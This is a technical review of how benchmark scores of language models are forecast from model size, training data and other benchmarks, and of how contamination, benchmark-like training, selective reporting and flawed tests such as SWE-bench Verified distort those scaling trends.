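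One exam-style test may predict another because the two share content. A model trained on a great deal of school mathematics will do well on every test that involves it, whatever the model's size. The curve would then predict accurately without measuring the effect of scale. Ruan and colleagues dealt with the plainest overlap by removing GSM8K from the inputs used to predict arithmetic. Subtler overlap is harder to remove. For example, HumanEval may predict agent scores simply because some agent tasks require code.

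Such overlap matters a great deal when estimating what ten times more compute would do, though it hardly affects predictions of a finished model's score on an expensive test. The S-curve treats an MMLU gain the same whether it came from more compute or better data. Ruan and colleagues even suggest that developers optimise training recipes for the first component. Its link to harder tests was estimated on models whose developers were not aiming at it, and might weaken once they were.

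They acknowledge two gaps in the method. It ignores contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data. If questions from the public benchmarks leak but those from the new test do not, the predicted score on the new test will be too high. It also ignores differences between models in a family, such as better data for the larger models, which would make the family's capabilities appear to grow faster with compute than they do.

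The team could not run most of the benchmarks on closed models in the same way as on open models, so they took the closed models' scores from the developers' papers and documentation, except for HumanEval, which they ran themselves. As a result, the two versions of GPT-4 in their table have identical scores on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 scores 85% on ARC and Llama 2 70B Chat scores 65%, but the gap on MMLU is only 7 points. Some of the ARC gap may come from different test procedures.

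Principal components also don't account for such quirks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, points out that the method in effect treats every score as free of error, so a benchmark's odd prompt format becomes part of the measured capability. Latent factor models, which psychologists use for exams and personality tests, instead give each test its own error term.

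Kearns compared the two approaches on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, he measured capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to scores on the held-out task using the weaker 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared errors, on a log-odds scale, were 3.56 for parameter count alone, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for a factor model that also takes parameter count as an input.

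This supports Ruan and colleagues' main claim, since benchmark scores were much better predictors than size. The factor model's lead over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Most of that lead comes from one task, and without that task the averages are 0.99 and 0.89.

Kearns also argues that the first component is mainly a stand-in for model size. In a typical fit, the component explained 76% of the variation in scores, and parameter count explained 53% of the variation in the component. Size therefore leaves about half of the component's variation unexplained, which is presumably why the component predicts better than size does. Later latent-skill models, such as Sloth, estimate skills and differences between model families together.

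### Newer models

In newer data, a single component still accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component explained 90% on five benchmarks, although only 19 models had complete scores. The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, so the single component does not describe every pair of tests. However, the study required as few as five models per pair, so this correlation is very uncertain.

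Such shares are less remarkable when a pool runs from very weak to very strong models, because almost any two tests will then rank the models in much the same order and one component will dominate. The share should fall when a factor that drives the whole range is held fixed. Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of parameter count.

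Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran a similar check on recent commercial models, most of which have no published size. The data covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model with several reasoning settings counts several times. The first component explained 79% of the variation, almost exactly the share in the pool of 2024. In a related three-factor analysis, the first factor correlated with release date (R² = 0.51). Removing the effect of date cut the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero.

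Zhu then tested whether several factors predict better than one number, using the other 11 benchmarks to predict scores on each of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step use of tools. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in scores, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage over the average was statistically reliable with linear methods, but the average did better with decision trees, which fitted worse overall.

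This extends the approach of Ruan and colleagues to models far stronger than any of theirs. But Zhu split the models into five groups and predicted each from the other four, without holding out the strongest models, so the result shows how well public scores fill in a missing score, not how well they forecast better models. The inputs also included the other three economic benchmarks, so shared content could explain part of the success.

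The smaller components are less stable. In the 2024 pool, the second component emphasised both mathematics and coding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites Burnham's analysis of newer models, in which the second component separated the two skills. Models at one end were strong at coding but weak at mathematics and vision, a profile so common among Anthropic's models that Burnham called it "Claudiness". Names for these components describe the pool at one moment, and a curve that relies on the second and third components may need refitting as the pool changes.

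Even the first component can mislead about the shape of a trend. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) scored 14 models on 950 metrics and judged how each metric changed with a general capability index. Replacing that index with the first principal component of five sub-scores left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but changed 30% of the judgments. This happened because the four strongest models lay within 0.13 of each other on the component but were spread over 0.42 on the index. Moving these models closer together makes the same gain on a metric look steeper, and their positions largely determine whether a curve seems to level off.

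## Statistical models that give each family its own level

Ruan and colleagues can predict how a finished model will do on a new test, but a developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs a forecast before that model exists. Few families have enough sizes for a reliable slope of their own. Two related statistical models therefore assume that every family gains the same amount of skill from a given increase in scale and that families differ only in their starting level. One small model from a new family is then enough to estimate that family's level.

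### A shared slope and separate levels

Suppose a model's benchmark score is σ(θ), where θ is a single measure of skill and σ is an S-curve, and that θ rises by 0.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. Two families each release a 7-billion-parameter model. The first scores 50%, so its θ is 0, and the second scores 73%, so its θ is 1. Increasing the size tenfold adds 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 to each model's θ, so the forecasts for the two 70-billion-parameter models are 76% and 90%.

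Everything in the forecast except the starting point comes from other families. If the first family's true slope is 0.3, its large model will score 67% instead of 76%, and this could not have been predicted from the small model's score.

*Sloth* applies the idea to several skills and 12 benchmarks at once. Each family f has its own level α on each skill k, and all families share the slopes β:

θ_fk = α_fk + β_k1·log N + β_k2·log D + β_k3·log N·log D.

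The last term lets the benefit of extra text depend on the model's size. Economists use the same kind of formula for firms that turn inputs into output, and they read the level as a firm's efficiency. Here the level absorbs data quality, instruction tuning and anything else that is constant within a family. The expected score on a benchmark is

score = γ + (1 − γ)·σ(λ·θ + b),

where γ is the score from pure guessing, λ holds one weight per skill and b sets how easy the benchmark is.

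Sharing the slopes greatly reduces the number of constants. With three skills, there are nine slopes in total. A separate compute slope for every family on every benchmark would require up to 636, since the data cover 53 families if base and instruction-tuned versions count separately.

### How well Sloth predicts larger models

In the main test, the team fit each method to the other families and only the smallest model of the test family, then predicted the scores of that family's larger models. When the test family was a base family, the team left its tuned counterpart out of the fit, and vice versa. *Sloth* often had lower average errors than the alternatives, which included an S-curve on compute alone (as in Owen's study), the same curve with family levels, and a version of the principal-component method. Its errors were also similar to or lower than those of a variant that gave every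 benchmark its own slopes, so describing 12 benchmarks with a few skills reduced accuracy little or not at all. For some benchmarks, even a version without family levels predicted nearly as well.

A second test included the two smallest models of each family in the fit, so that a competing method could estimate a separate slope for each family. The results were much the same. The shared slope is therefore a better guess than a line through two points, but that line is a weak baseline because two noisy points give a very noisy slope. The test does not show that families scale alike, and the Phi and BLOOM models compared earlier gained at different rates even on the log-odds scale.

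Because the method forecasts skills from N and D, it can forecast scores on tests it was not built on. The team left Llama 3 70B out, predicted its skills, and used a curve linking skills to HumanEval scores in other models to predict its HumanEval score. The forecasts for the base and tuned versions had what the paper calls "decent accuracy". For AgentBench, the team had to drop the family levels to avoid overfitting.

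They also forecast how much a model gains from several attempts at a question. If p is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with p = 0.1 has a 65% chance of solving the question within ten attempts. The forecasts for three held-out models on MATH matched the measured curves well. However, the team estimated the link between skills and each question from only seven models, so success with three more is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a different set.

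The skills are unlabeled, so people have to interpret them. With three skills, the team judged that the weights represented reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, but the instruction-following interpretation did not hold when they fitted two or four skills.

### Skills defined by anchor benchmarks

Cai and colleagues, a group that includes most of the *Sloth* team, keep the same equation for skill and change three things around it.

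They defined each skill by an anchor benchmark that depends on that skill alone. The anchors are MATH, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions), HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. The other eight benchmarks can depend on all four skills. They chose the number of skills using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. It improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four. They chose the anchors by judgement. "Mathematical skill" here means whatever raises MATH scores, which could include practice on similar questions.

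Second, they treat an observed score as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1. Its mean μ is the expected score from the formula above, and its variance is

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ),

with a separate φ for each benchmark. If μ is 0.6 and φ is 100, scores scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Third, family levels are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each skill, whereas in *Sloth* each level is a free constant. Treating the levels as random lets Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, provided the model is correct. It also lets them calculate standard errors for the slopes.

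Their data come from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 285 models in 170 families. The table shows the shared slopes, with standard errors in brackets. (The best sizes that the paper derives from these slopes imply natural logarithms, with N in billions and D in trillions.)

| Anchor benchmark | Log size | Log tokens | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
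| IFEval | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| HellaSwag | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

Skill is measured in units of the typical difference between families. At 1 trillion tokens, doubling the model size raises the HellaSwag skill by 0.84 × 0.69 = 0.58 and the MATH skill by 0.30. At 1 billion parameters, doubling the tokens raises the MATH skill by 0.54. Cai and colleagues describe instruction following as only weakly related to scale, which fits with it usually coming from later tuning. But because of the product term, the size slope for IFEval depends on the token count. At 15 trillion tokens, the slope is 0.190 + 0.154 × 2.71 = 0.61, not far below the figure for BIG-Bench Hard.

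### What single-model families do to the slope

The 285 models belong to 170 families, an average of 1.7 per family. At least 55 families must have only one model, because 170 families of two would require 340 models. Each member beyond a family's second raises that minimum by one, so BLOOM, with five members, raises it by three. On version 2 of the leaderboard, which supplies three of the four anchors, at least 77 of the 146 families have a single model.

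When each family has its own free constant, as in *Sloth*, the only model from a family does not affect the estimated slope, because the family's constant can adjust to match its scores. If family levels are instead treated as random draws from a common distribution, large deviations from the average are unlikely, so a large model with high scores counts partly as evidence that size helps, even if it is the only one from its family. The estimate of the shared slope is then a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between families.

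An invented example gives an idea of the weights. Take 20 families with two models each, which differ by one unit of log size and centre on the average size. Add 60 lone models, each one unit above or below that average. Family levels have a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining scatter has one of 0.5. The precision of the slope from within families is 20 × 0.5/0.25 = 40, and from the lone models it is 60 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 48. If skill rises by 0.4 per unit within families and by 0.8 across lone models, the estimate is

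(40 × 0.4 + 48 × 0.8)/88 = 0.62.

This is a good use of data if a family's level is unrelated to its size or token count, as the model of Cai and colleagues assumes. Otherwise, the lone models bring back the confounding between families described earlier, which in extreme cases can produce a Simpson's paradox.

The token slopes are the most vulnerable to confounding by other differences between families. Models in a family often train on the same amount of text, as the Llama 2 models did with 2 trillion tokens each. The effect of tokens can't be estimated within such a family, so the estimate has to come largely from comparing families. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, but it also came later and had a newer recipe. The steep token slope for MATH could therefore partly reflect better recipes, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones on MATH at the same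 compute.

The two analyses disagree here. *Sloth* attributes its reasoning skill, which weighs heavily on MATH, mainly to model size, with only a small role for tokens. The family terms may not be the only reason, because the analyses also define their skills differently and use different pools. Cai and colleagues cite Roberts and colleagues (2025) in support of their result, who found that reasoning tasks can benefit more from extra tokens and knowledge tasks from extra parameters.

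### Best sizes at the edge of the data

Cai and colleagues use the slopes to ask how a developer should divide a compute budget between size and tokens to maximise one skill. For 1.6 × 10²² operations, their answers are:

| Skill to maximise | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.18 billion | 15 trillion |
| IFEval | 1.06 billion | 2.52 trillion |
| HellaSwag or BIG-Bench Hard | 17.8 billion | 0.15 trillion |

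The first row is a tiny model that no one should train, because it has about 83,000 tokens per parameter and the optimum under the corrected Chinchilla constants is about 20. Its 15 trillion tokens are the upper limit that Cai and colleagues set to stay within their data, and the 0.15 trillion in the last row are the lower limit.

These extremes follow from the form of the equation. With a fixed budget, log N + log D is constant, so without a product term skill is a straight line in log N and its highest point is always at one end. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues avoids this because the gains from size and from data both shrink as each grows. Only IFEval has a product term large enough to put the best size inside the range. Cai and colleagues flag the boundary solutions themselves. The table is a useful summary of which skills go with large models in the pool and which with long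 training, but it should not guide the design of a training run.

### Prediction intervals

A forecast from *Sloth* is a single number. Cai and colleagues instead give a range meant to contain the score 95% of the time. To build it, they repeat three steps many times:

1. Draw a set of slopes and other shared constants from the normal distribution that describes their uncertainty.
2. Draw a level for the family, given the scores of its smaller models.
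3. Compute the expected score of the larger model and draw an observed score from the beta distribution around it.

The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval.

They tested this on ten larger models, including Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, and kept the smaller models from the same families in the fit. For each family, they refitted the statistical model without the larger model or any relative of the same size. To forecast the tuned version of Llama 3 70B, for example, they also left out the base version and everything derived from it, because otherwise the data would contain a close copy of the answer.

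The paper's main text reports that nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but it gives neither a coverage rate nor an average error for the point forecasts. Ten models on 12 benchmarks give at most 120 intervals, and correct 95% intervals should miss about six of 120 scores. "Nearly all" is consistent with that, but also with intervals that are too wide. The effective number of tests is far below 120, because the ten models come from only six recipes, four of which appear in both base and tuned form, and a wrong family level would shift a model's scores on many benchmarks together.

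Most intervals were narrow, except on GPQA and MuSR (a test of reasoning over long stories), where scores do not rise consistently with size. The width comes mostly from the scatter of scores around the curve rather than from uncertainty in the constants, so adding more families would hardly narrow the intervals.

### Assumptions behind the standard errors

Cai and colleagues treat the families as independent, although they are not a random sample. Both analyses count a fine-tuned model as a separate family from its base because the effects of tuning are hard to predict. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that one pretraining run can produce several families. The dataset of Cai and colleagues lists seven separate families, calme-2.1 to calme-2.7, whose names indicate that they are versions of Qwen2. Four of the seven consist of a single model with 7 billion parameters. Their levels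 are presumably close together, so the true standard errors are probably larger than the published ones.

About a third of the scores are also missing. Version 1 of the leaderboard has six of the 12 benchmarks and version 2 has the other six. The data include 168 models from version 1 and 215 from version 2, but only 98 appear on both. Cai and colleagues assume that, among models with the same skills, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

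This could fail if developers in the version 2 era trained heavily on school mathematics. Their models would do better on GSM8K than their skills imply, but GSM8K is part of version 1, and many of these models were not tested on it there. The fitted link between skill and GSM8K would then describe older models, and forecasts for newer ones would be too low. The 98 models on both versions help connect the two halves of the table, but Cai and colleagues concede that this kind of bias cannot be ruled out.

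### A general factor and contributor effects

A different way to divide up ability comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, who studied more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of version 2. They worked mostly with answers to individual questions. In their preferred model, the chance that a model answers question j of benchmark k correctly is

σ(a_j·g + c_j·s_k − d_j).

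Here g is a general ability that affects every question, s_k is a specific ability that affects only benchmark k, d_j is the difficulty of question j, and a_j and c_j are weights. The general and specific abilities are defined to be uncorrelated, so s_k measures only what benchmark k's questions have in common beyond g.

They compared six such structures on random samples of questions. The one with a general factor and uncorrelated specific factors predicted held-out answers best or joint best. A structure with six correlated abilities and no general factor did clearly worse. It resembles Cai and colleagues' model of correlated skills, but it ties each benchmark to a single ability.

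Hardy and colleagues then regressed g and the six specific abilities on log₁₀ of model size, with terms for the type of tuning and a random level for each contributor. The contributor grouping comes from the leaderboard's records and covers who submitted a model and how well they documented it. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than architecture and type of tuning together. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43%.

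| Ability | Gain per tenfold size | Reliability | Effect of a chat template | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (g) | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

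A chat template is a fixed layout for conversations and a sign that a model has had instruction tuning. Reliability is β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the estimated effect and τ² is how much it varies between fits. For g, a reliability of 0.97 means that the slope of 1.05 varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.18. (The paper's text describes a small negative effect of size on MuSR, while its table lists +0.04. With a reliability of 0.07, neither sign deserves much weight.)

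Hardy and colleagues contrast the 0.97 reliability of the slope for g with the 0.53 reliability of a slope fitted to raw scores, and conclude that a single scaling law for raw scores is misleading. They note that the two figures measure different things. The raw-score figure includes variation across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning. The figure for g comes from repeated fits to different samples of questions, after controlling for contributors and tuning. About half of the instability in the raw-score slope involves differences between benchmarks, which a general factor removes by design. Leaving out those differences would raise 0.53 to about 0.70, and some of the remaining gap may come from how they calculated the two figures.

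### Comparing the two sets of slopes

Cai and colleagues find that the skill behind BIG-Bench Hard rises steeply with size, and Hardy and colleagues find no effect of size on the ability specific to that benchmark. Both findings can be true because only Hardy and colleagues first remove what all benchmarks share. Cai and colleagues have no general factor, so the shared part is spread across their four skills, and their family levels for BIG-Bench Hard correlate above 0.5 with those for MATH and HellaSwag.

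On a BIG-Bench Hard question with a weight of 1 on g and 0.5 on the specific ability, a tenfold increase in size raises the term inside σ by 1.05 − 0.5 × 0.05, or about 1.03. This raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 74%, almost entirely through g. Hardy and colleagues' claim that size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning covers only the part of reasoning that is separate from general ability.

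The two studies agree more closely on instruction following, where tuning matters more than size. Cai and colleagues compared the family levels of Yi-1.5 and its chat version and found the chat version clearly better on the IFEval skill, with little difference on the others. The studies also agree on GPQA and MuSR, which scale poorly in one study and have specific abilities that barely depend on size in the other. They agree only partly on knowledge. Hardy and colleagues find a further gain from size on MMLU-Pro beyond g, but its reliability is just 0.57.

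A family level holds a recipe roughly fixed, which is what someone scaling up that recipe needs. The contributor level in the regression by Hardy and colleagues does not, because one contributor may submit tuned versions of several base models, and many contributors tune the same one. The regression also has no token counts, so if larger models in the pool trained on more text, the size slope includes some of the benefit of that text. Its slope for g describes how general ability rises with size among submissions to one leaderboard, after allowing for who submitted them and how they were tuned. Hardy and colleagues warn against interpreting this slope causally. They also warn that statistical models with a general factor tend to exaggerate that factor in data on people, and it is unknown whether the same happens with language models.

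## Tuning toward benchmarks and leaderboards

A separate level for each family removes any advantage that lifts all of the family's models equally. Tuning toward a benchmark sometimes gives such an equal lift, but developers may tune small models harder than large ones, or new models harder than old ones. The tuning takes four forms:

- Questions from the test end up in the training data, which is contamination.
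- Developers write or select training data that resembles the test.
- Someone makes many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. The versions may be checkpoints, fine-tunes or merges (models made by averaging the weights of several others).
- A company tests private variants on a leaderboard and publishes only the best one.

### When an inflated score changes the slope

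Let b be the number of points that tuning adds to a model's score. A straight line fitted to the inflated scores has a slope that is wrong by

cov(b, log C) / var(log C).

If tuning adds the same number of points, b, to every model's score, the covariance between b and log₁₀ compute is zero, and tuning raises the fitted line without changing its slope. Suppose instead that tuning adds 4 points to the newer half of a pool of models and nothing to the older half. The newer models average ten times the compute of the older ones, and log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. The covariance is then 1 and the variance of log₁₀ compute is 0.5, so the fitted slope is too steep by 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Adding a release-date term to the regression would remove most of this error.

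How much a 5-point gain in accuracy adds to the log-odds depends on the starting score. Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while raising one from 85% to 90% adds 0.46. If every model gains 5 points, a regression on accuracy still gives the right slope, but a regression on log-odds usually gives one that is too steep.

### Leaked questions and model size

Size affects contamination in two opposite ways. A leaked question helps only a model that would otherwise have got it wrong, and large models get fewer questions wrong. But large models also memorise more of their training data. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions without help, and that it has memorised a random share s of them and always gets those right. Its score is

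p + s(1 − p).

If a small model can solve 40% of a benchmark's questions and a large one can solve 80%, the gain from size is 40 points. If both have memorised 10% of the questions, they score 46% and 82%, and the gain shrinks to 36 points. If the large model has memorised 30% while the small one has still memorised 10%, the large model scores 86% and the gain returns to 40 points. In this example, contamination flattens the trend until the large model has memorised three times as many questions as the small one, and makes it too steep beyond that.

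*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers deliberately leaked test questions into training data to measure the effect. In one, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, scores rose predictably with model size and with the number of times each leaked example appeared. In another, leaked translation pairs inflated the translation scores of 8-billion-parameter models more than those of 1-billion-parameter models. Larger models therefore seem to gain more from the same leak, but the models tested were small, and nobody knows how often each question appears in a commercial developer's training data.

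The timing of a leak also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an experiment that inserted benchmark questions into pretraining, cites earlier work showing that the effect can fade as training continues. A leak during fine-tuning comes at the end, so its effect has little time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an example with a 7-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing a third of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%, while fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%. A few thousand leaked examples thus produced more than half the gain from using 80 times as much clean data, with no change in pretraining compute.

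Restricting a pool to base models does not guarantee uncontaminated scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by showing them a few test examples and letting them continue the text. Some models wrote out complete test questions that were not in the prompt, with options and answers. The paper proposes recomputing each score by marking every leaked question wrong while keeping the total number of questions unchanged. In the notation above, this gives p(1 − s), so the true score lies between the recomputed and reported scores. However, if s is the same at every model size, the slopes of both scores are 1 − s times the true slope. Excluding the leaked questions entirely recovers p if the check finds all of them and they are no easier than the rest.

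### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a public software project. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

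Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description left out. The 138 tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 flawed tasks are at least 16% of it. If models could solve these tasks only by luck or recall, the highest score they could legitimately earn would be about 84%.

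OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in up to 15 rounds per task to see whether they could reproduce the task text or the original fix. All three could do so for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that described the required change. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month improvement. However, OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 depended on recall or how much contamination raised scores overall, so the 6.2 points are not an estimate of inflation.

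The main danger for a scaling trend is that exposure grows with time. Newer models can train on more text about the benchmark and often use more compute, so a slope fitted to old and new models together becomes too steep. The flawed tasks flatten the slope by holding down the scores of strong models that have not seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

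### Training data that resembles the test

Training on material similar to a benchmark can make a model truly better at the tested task, but the improvement may not fully carry over to other tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on anonymous answers from two models. They fine-tuned three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations. They then measured how often a judge model preferred each version's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena questions.

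| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an automated judge is not the same as the Arena. That is a fair criticism of the exact figure, but the experiment does show that a developer can gain a great deal on one kind of question without gaining on another. It used a single model size, so it cannot show whether the gain depends on size. If a family uses the same mixture at every size, much of the gain should raise the whole trend without changing its slope. The slope changes if only some sizes get the mixture, or if large models already learn the same skills from ordinary text.

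### A new version of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the combined effect of leaked questions and similar training data on GSM8K scores. They paid people to write, without using language models, a private test called GSM1k. Its 1,205 problems match GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers. Nineteen people asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain lower model scores on GSM1k.

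Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new test. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. The table compares the smallest and largest tested sizes in six families, using the paper's score for each model. A positive gap means the model did better on the old test.

| Family | Sizes compared | Gap at the small size | Gap at the large size | Gain from size on GSM8K | Gain from size on GSM1k |
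|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 5.4 | 1.1 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| Yi, chat versions | 6B, 34B | 8.0 | 3.5 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Xwin-Math | 7B, 70B | 6.0 | 3.4 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| CodeLlama | 7B, 70B | −0.7 | 2.4 | 35.2 | 32.1 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 1.5 | 4.3 | 33.4 | 30.6 |

The old test understates the benefit of size in the first four families and overstates it in the last two. The change for Llama 3 is 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so none of these differences is conclusive alone. The formula for leaked questions predicts the more common pattern when models of different sizes have memorised similar shares. Zhang, Da and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. They doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone, and think it more likely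 that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 scored 5 and 6 points lower on the new test, so the slope between them hardly changed. But small models with high scores flatten the trend in a pool of models, and the inflation in these two scores flattens it further. Phi-2 still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, so most of its advantage over other models of its size was real.

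### Picking the best of many versions

Scores depend partly on luck even when no training data resembles the test. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and a model that scores 80% on it has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If someone tests ten equally good versions of a model and keeps the highest score, that score will usually overstate how good the model is.

If scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 points too high. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten versions of a family's small model but trains the large model, which is 100 times bigger, only once. The measured gain from size is then on average 1.54 points too small over two tenfold increases, which understates the slope by about 0.8 points per tenfold increase. Picking the best of ten only for the large model would overstate the slope by the same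 amount, and doing so at both sizes would not change it.

Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which reduces the expected gain from luck. If the noise in any two versions' scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured such correlations in five fine-tunes of one small Qwen model. The correlation was 0.90 across all individual questions but 0.46 for the average of the MMLU and GSM8K scores, because GSM8K has few questions and contributed 91% of the noise in that average. The table gives the expected gain in points for both values.

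| Versions tested | Independent noise | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 0.71 |

Assuming the lower correlation by default is not safe. The correlation for the average score rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the unit of random variation.

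Versions also differ in real quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise is still 1 point, the highest-scoring of ten independent versions will, on average, score 3.4 points above the mean. About 2.7 of those points are real and 0.7 are luck. Retesting that version would remove only the luck. But if only one model size received this search, all 3.4 points distort the slope of the scaling trend, because the real gain comes from trying ten recipes and not from size.

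Leaderboards encourage this kind of search, and small models take the least compute to modify and test. A curve drawn through the best model at each size therefore rises too slowly if there are 50 entries at the small sizes and two at the large ones. The 98th percentile that Zhang, Jin and colleagues used for their scaling curves is much less sensitive to the number of entries. Fitting a separate level for each contributor, as Hardy and colleagues did in their regression, helps only if that contributor searches equally hard at every size.

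Zhang, Da and colleagues also tested several little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many scored substantially lower on GSM1k. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring entries from different providers on the leaderboard's first version. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even before allowing for any hidden search. Such small differences matter less for a trend over a hundredfold range of model sizes than for the ranking. The leaderboard, now closed, used different benchmarks in its two versions, so scores from each reflect different amounts of past tuning.

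### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j to π_i/(π_i + π_j). The published score is a rescaled logarithm of that strength. On the usual chess-style scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 11 points just under 52%.

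Singh and colleagues collected data on two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test several private variants at once and publish only one of them. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none in those months. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

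The two summaries of the simulated benefit conflict. One gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and the other gives about 50 points from 20. More variants should help more, so they cannot both describe the same simulation. The gain is roughly the assumed standard deviation between variants times 1.54 for 10 variants or 1.87 for 20. The two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, and the size of this spread is in dispute.

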